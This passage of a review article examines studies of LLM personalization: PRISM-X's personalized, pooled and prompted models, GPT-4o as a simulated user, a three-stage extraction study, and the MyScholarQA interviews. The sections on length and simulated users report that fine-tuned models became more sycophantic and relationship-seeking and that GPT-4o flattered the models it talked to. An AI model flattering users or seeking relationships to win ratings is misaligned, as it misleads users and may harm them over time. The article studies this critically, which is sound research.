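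The personalized model's lead over the pooled one is hard to distinguish from zero. The rating gap of 1.46 points is statistically significant, but the same person's ratings otherwise varied with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The gap in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and the gap in final rankings was far from significant. Participants ranked the personalized model above the pooled one 51% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 53%). If the true rate is 51%, researchers would need about 10,000 such comparisons for its difference from 50% to be twice the standard error.

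### Failed responses and the rating gap

Technical failures make the 1.46 points less secure. In about 7% of conversations, participants saw an error message in place of an answer, and a failure on the first turn cost a model about 56 points. The pooled model failed most often. Kirk and colleagues' main analysis corrects for this by estimating an average penalty for a failure, and an appendix compares other ways of dealing with it:

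| Treatment of failures | Personalized model's lead over base | Pooled model's lead over base | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.30 | 2.26 | 4.04 |
| Estimated penalty (main analysis) | 5.78 | 4.33 | 1.46 |
| Leave out the failed conversations | 6.23 | 5.33 | 0.90 |
| Leave out every trial with a failure | 6.23 | 5.55 | 0.68 |
| Leave out every participant who saw a failure | 6.20 | 5.79 | 0.41 |

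Kirk and colleagues call their findings robust, which is true of the gain from fine-tuning, but the gap between the two fine-tuned models shrinks as the analysis becomes stricter. The gap's standard error in the main analysis is about 0.7 points, and excluding data is unlikely to reduce it, so the last three gaps could easily be due to chance. The difference in first choices is more robust and barely changes when the analysis excludes every trial with a failure.

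### Length, flattery and the feeling of being known

Both fine-tuned models wrote longer first answers than the base model, averaging 355 characters against 306. The prompted model averaged 262. Since participants tended to choose longer answers, Kirk and colleagues repeated the analysis with length held constant. For choices and rankings, the table gives odds ratios, where 1 means a model did as well as the base model.

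| Measure | Pooled model | Pooled, length held constant | Personalized model | Personalized, length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Ranked best after conversation | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating | +4.33 | +2.54 | +5.78 | +3.26 |

Length accounts for much of the gain from fine-tuning and for most of the prompted model's poor results. But controlling for length can also remove a real benefit if the extra text is useful. The problem is worse for the last two rows, which use the length of the whole conversation, because people talk longer to a model they already like, so that length is partly a result of preference.

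The personalized model still leads the base model when length is held constant, and Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the individual vectors do more than add length. The pooled model is the better comparison, and in the final rankings it has the same odds ratio as the personalized model once length is held constant. Even the difference between these two models in first answers could come from the personalized model's different training objective. Testing the same model with another participant's vectors would show whether the vectors matter.

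Fine-tuning also raised the models' scores for sycophancy by 0.50, relationship-seeking by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46, on ten-point scales graded by GPT-5.4. Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. Multiplying each increase by the trait's association with ratings gives a rough estimate of how much it added to them: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These estimates rest on correlations, but they suggest that nearly half of the gain linked to these traits comes from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which could harm users over time. The experiment lasted under an hour, so it can't show whether they do.

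Participants also said which model seemed most personalized to them, and in 79% of trials they named the one whose first answer they liked best. They judged the pooled model, which had no information about them, more personalized than the base model, and the prompted model, which had a written description of them, less personalized. Users' impressions of personalization are therefore poor evidence that a model has information about them.

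### How far the results extend

The poor result for prompting applies to small open models with simple instructions. Kirk and colleagues did not optimize their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better in the strongest commercial models. In their experiment, though, participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version 6 points lower than the smaller one. The paper is inconsistent about what caused the differences between prompted versions. A footnote gives average ratings of 52 for prompts with demographic facts and 59 for prompts with summaries, but the regression in the appendix finds a difference of less than one point between the two.

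The small benefit of the user vectors has several possible explanations. PRISM may contain too few judgements from each participant to learn that person's taste. The participants may want mostly the same things, as the results of Eldagla and colleagues suggest. Kirk and colleagues add that the pooled model may already pick up some individual taste from the topics people choose.

Participants' tastes might also have changed between 2023 and 2025, as the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. Yet nearly all of them still agreed with their earlier descriptions of how a model should behave. When given the chance to edit these descriptions, 47% did, mostly with small changes. Of 20 themes, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

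People's choices may change even when their descriptions stay the same, and the vectors came from choices. PRISM-X links more than 67,000 new judgements to the old profiles, so researchers could test whether choices are stable. They could fit one set of vectors to a person's 2023 choices and another to part of their 2025 choices, then see which better predicts the remaining 2025 choices.

A survey at the end asked participants how acceptable they found six sources of information for personalization. Averaged across usefulness, control and comfort, the scores were 76 out of 100 for written instructions, 73 for ratings of answers, 64 for chat history, 61 for demographic facts, 50 for psychological traits, and 36 for facial expressions or eye movements (calculated from the published regression). Chat history scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for leaving participants in control. Participants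 had twice volunteered to rate chatbots, so they may be more comfortable with ratings than the general public.

### The same experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. In both versions, GPT-4o received the person's demographics, self-description and instructions for how a model should behave. In one, it also read the participant's four real conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it was told only the subject of the conversations, held its own, and then ranked the models.

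They measured individual agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. Four models form six pairs, so if $C$ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{6}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0. For comparison, Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the person gave in the same trial.

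| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the participant | Average $\tau$ with the participant | Correlation of overall model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | |

The overall scores agree almost perfectly, but the individual rankings hardly agree at all. This is possible because errors about individuals can cancel out in the total. If half the participants prefer model A and half prefer model B, a simulator that gets every person's preference wrong will still produce an even split.

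The published win rates make it possible to calculate how little a simulator needs to know. Imagine one that ignores the profiles and draws each ranking at random, favouring models in proportion to their overall popularity. Over many trials, its totals would match the participants' almost exactly, but its average $\tau$ with them would be about 0.04. A simulator that gave everybody the same ranking, in order of overall popularity, would do better. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which participants ranked the more popular model $i$ above model $j$, its expected agreement is

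$$\bar\tau = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j}(2p_{ij}-1) \approx 0.18.$$

This is more than GPT-4o achieved when it held its own conversations. GPT-4o did slightly better than 0.18 when it read the real conversations, but it may have done so partly by recognizing which conversation went well, and it wouldn't need a profile for that.

The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are also less impressive than they look, because each is calculated from only four models. Participants' overall scores for the two fine-tuned models were almost equal and well above the other two, so swapping the top two scores would leave the correlation at 0.99. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it wrongly ranked the pooled model first, an error in the comparison that matters most for personalization.

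Some of the errors in individual rankings came from the order of the models. Participants ranked the model in any given position best in 23% to 29% of trials. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first of the four models best in 45% of trials and the last in 7%. The researchers had shuffled the order, so this bias cancelled out in the totals, but it still distorted many individual rankings.

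The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o chose familiar debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real participants raised topics such as abortion, immigration to Britain and recent news. GPT-4o also wrote polished messages and often flattered the model it was talking to, which real people almost never did. The tested models responded to this with more opinionated, more specific and more sycophantic answers than they gave people. A developer who relies on such conversations therefore tests the model under conditions that its users won't create.

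GPT-4o is an old model now, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced simulators exist. Their result is most useful as a warning to check whether a new simulator predicts an individual's ranking better than the population's average ranking does.

### Where personalization goes wrong

PRISM-X shows how much people liked the final answers but not which step failed when personalization didn't help. A June 2026 study by Zhang, Liu and August divides personalization into three stages. A model first extracts facts about a user from past conversations, then decides which are relevant to a new question, and finally writes an answer that uses them. The data cover 50 WildChat users and 550 conversations, and three paid annotators judged every stage.

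Extraction was harder from real conversations than from synthetic ones. Annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations to be doubtful or wrong. GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful facts from both sources by cause, and 54% were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. In another 16%, the extraction model had treated the content of a task as information about the user, such as crediting someone with five years in marketing because a fictional cover letter mentioned them. In a trial with 250 facts, a small model trained on the annotators' judgements flagged unsupported facts for revision, and the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

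For the second stage, Zhang, Liu and August paired the users' facts with 41 prompts from LIMA, a collection of instructions written by other people. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the five language models tested marked 40% to 60%. For example, one pair combined the fact that a user is creative with a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. An untrained model proposed relating the explanation to creative processes, although a plain definition would be enough.

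The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. A benchmark builder who checks one LLM judge against another could therefore find high agreement even when people would reject the labels.

In the third stage, models received only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators rated 54.6% of personalized answers no better than generic ones, including ties. Their average rating was 3.18 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, a very slight preference for personalized answers. LLM judges gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 to 4.02.

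One reason is that several open models, when used as judges, gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators were indifferent to such phrases. Models that used them more often in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges, although this finding is tentative because it is based on only five models.

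### Whose judgement counts as human?

The annotators were outsiders who had to guess what the WildChat users would want, and those users had never asked the LIMA questions. The annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31 for both the extracted facts and the final answers. The way they were selected may have raised these figures. After a pilot for the second stage, the team removed two people whose answers differed greatly from the rest and chose three who agreed fairly well. The same three judged the final answers. Such screening helps exclude careless workers, but it can also exclude people with unusual tastes, whom personalization is supposed to serve.

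Low agreement among the annotators also makes the LLM judges look worse than they are. The best judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the annotators' average rating. But two annotators had a correlation of only 0.33 with each other, which implies that a fourth annotator of the same kind would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the three. The best judge was therefore not much worse than another person at ordering the answers. It also gave the most inflated ratings, so researchers need to check both how well a judge orders answers and whether it exaggerates how much personalization improves them.

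### Researchers judge reports written for them

Balepur and colleagues worked with real users who asked their own questions. They built MyScholarQA, a deep-research tool that searches the scientific literature and writes a long report with citations. It first infers a profile of the user from papers the user selects. When the user asks a question, it proposes ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and the user accepts, edits or rejects them. It then writes the report and highlights the tailored passages.

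The team first tested MyScholarQA offline, as is usual. They paired questions from an existing benchmark with synthetic users, each based on one first author's papers, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the results. MyScholarQA's inferences about users were 97% accurate, and it outscored the non-personalized system it was built on across all five measures of report quality. Given the user's profile, Gemini preferred the personalized proposals to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time, whereas five students in an earlier study had liked the two kinds about equally. The model was judging which proposals fitted a profile, which is easier than judging whether a person wants them.

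Twenty-one computer science researchers then used the tool in 90-minute interviews. Each brought five papers and three questions, and they explained their reactions aloud. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, and their objections to the rest fell mainly into nine types:

| Output | Frequent problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| | A claim about all of the user's work that is true of only part | 17.9% |
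| | A habit of the whole field presented as personal | 12.8% |
| | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Proposal | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| | Off the topic of the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| | Ignores part of the user's request | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues say that their offline metrics could detect none of these problems. That is slightly too strong, since one metric measured how often reports followed the chosen proposals. But it counted a proposal as followed if the report did so at any point, so it could miss a request that the report followed only in part.

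They also tested whether LLM judges could find the problems when told what to look for. Four models received a definition of each problem, six examples and the same material the user had seen, and predicted whether the user had been satisfied. None of them did significantly better than a judge that always answered "satisfied", which would be right two thirds of the time because the test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one.

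This shows that the judges weren't accurate enough to replace the users, but they may still have learned something. A judge that caught half the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged a quarter of the liked ones would also score exactly two thirds, despite telling them apart well above chance. One of the two liked outputs was also chosen to resemble the disliked one in style, which made the task harder. Balepur and colleagues accept that a model trained on more of this feedback might do better.

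Some findings from the interviews would be hard to capture in any offline metric. A few participants rejected good proposals because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out. Others saw no highlighted text for a proposal they had accepted and concluded that the literature contained nothing on it, when the tool had made an error.

### From a benchmark score to a benefit

The three studies test different steps between a benchmark score and a benefit to the user.

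| Study | Who judged | Main comparison | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-X | The people whose preferences trained the model | Personalized, pooled, prompted and base models | Whether a model with higher benchmark accuracy pleases users more |
| Zhang, Liu and August | Outsiders | Personalized and generic answers, with separate checks on the earlier stages | Whether the users would agree with the outsiders |
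| Balepur and colleagues | Users with their own papers and questions | Human reactions and offline scores for one tool | Whether the same users would have liked generic reports as much |

PRISM-X is the strongest test of personalization itself because participants judged blind and a pooled model was among the choices. It can't show how well benchmark accuracy predicts satisfaction, because it includes only one model of each fine-tuned type. To find out, researchers would have to train several personalized models that differ in their accuracy on held-out PRISM pairs and have the same participants compare them. Ma and colleagues tried something similar with six reward models, but a language model judged the answers.

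The three-stage study is the most useful for someone repairing a system, since it shows that many errors arise before the model starts writing its answer. Judging whether the repairs help requires the missing users, because an outsider may reject as unsupported a fact that the user knows is true, or accept a plausible claim that is false.

The interviews come closest to ordinary use and are the best of the three at finding problems nobody had thought to measure. But there is no satisfaction rate for a generic tool to compare with the 73%. Only the earlier study directly compared reports. All five students in it preferred the personalized ones, but five people are too few to show how often others would.

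None of the three followed people long enough to see whether personalization left them better off. One of the 21 researchers thought MyScholarQA could save time "on the order of days", but nobody measured how long the work took with or without it.
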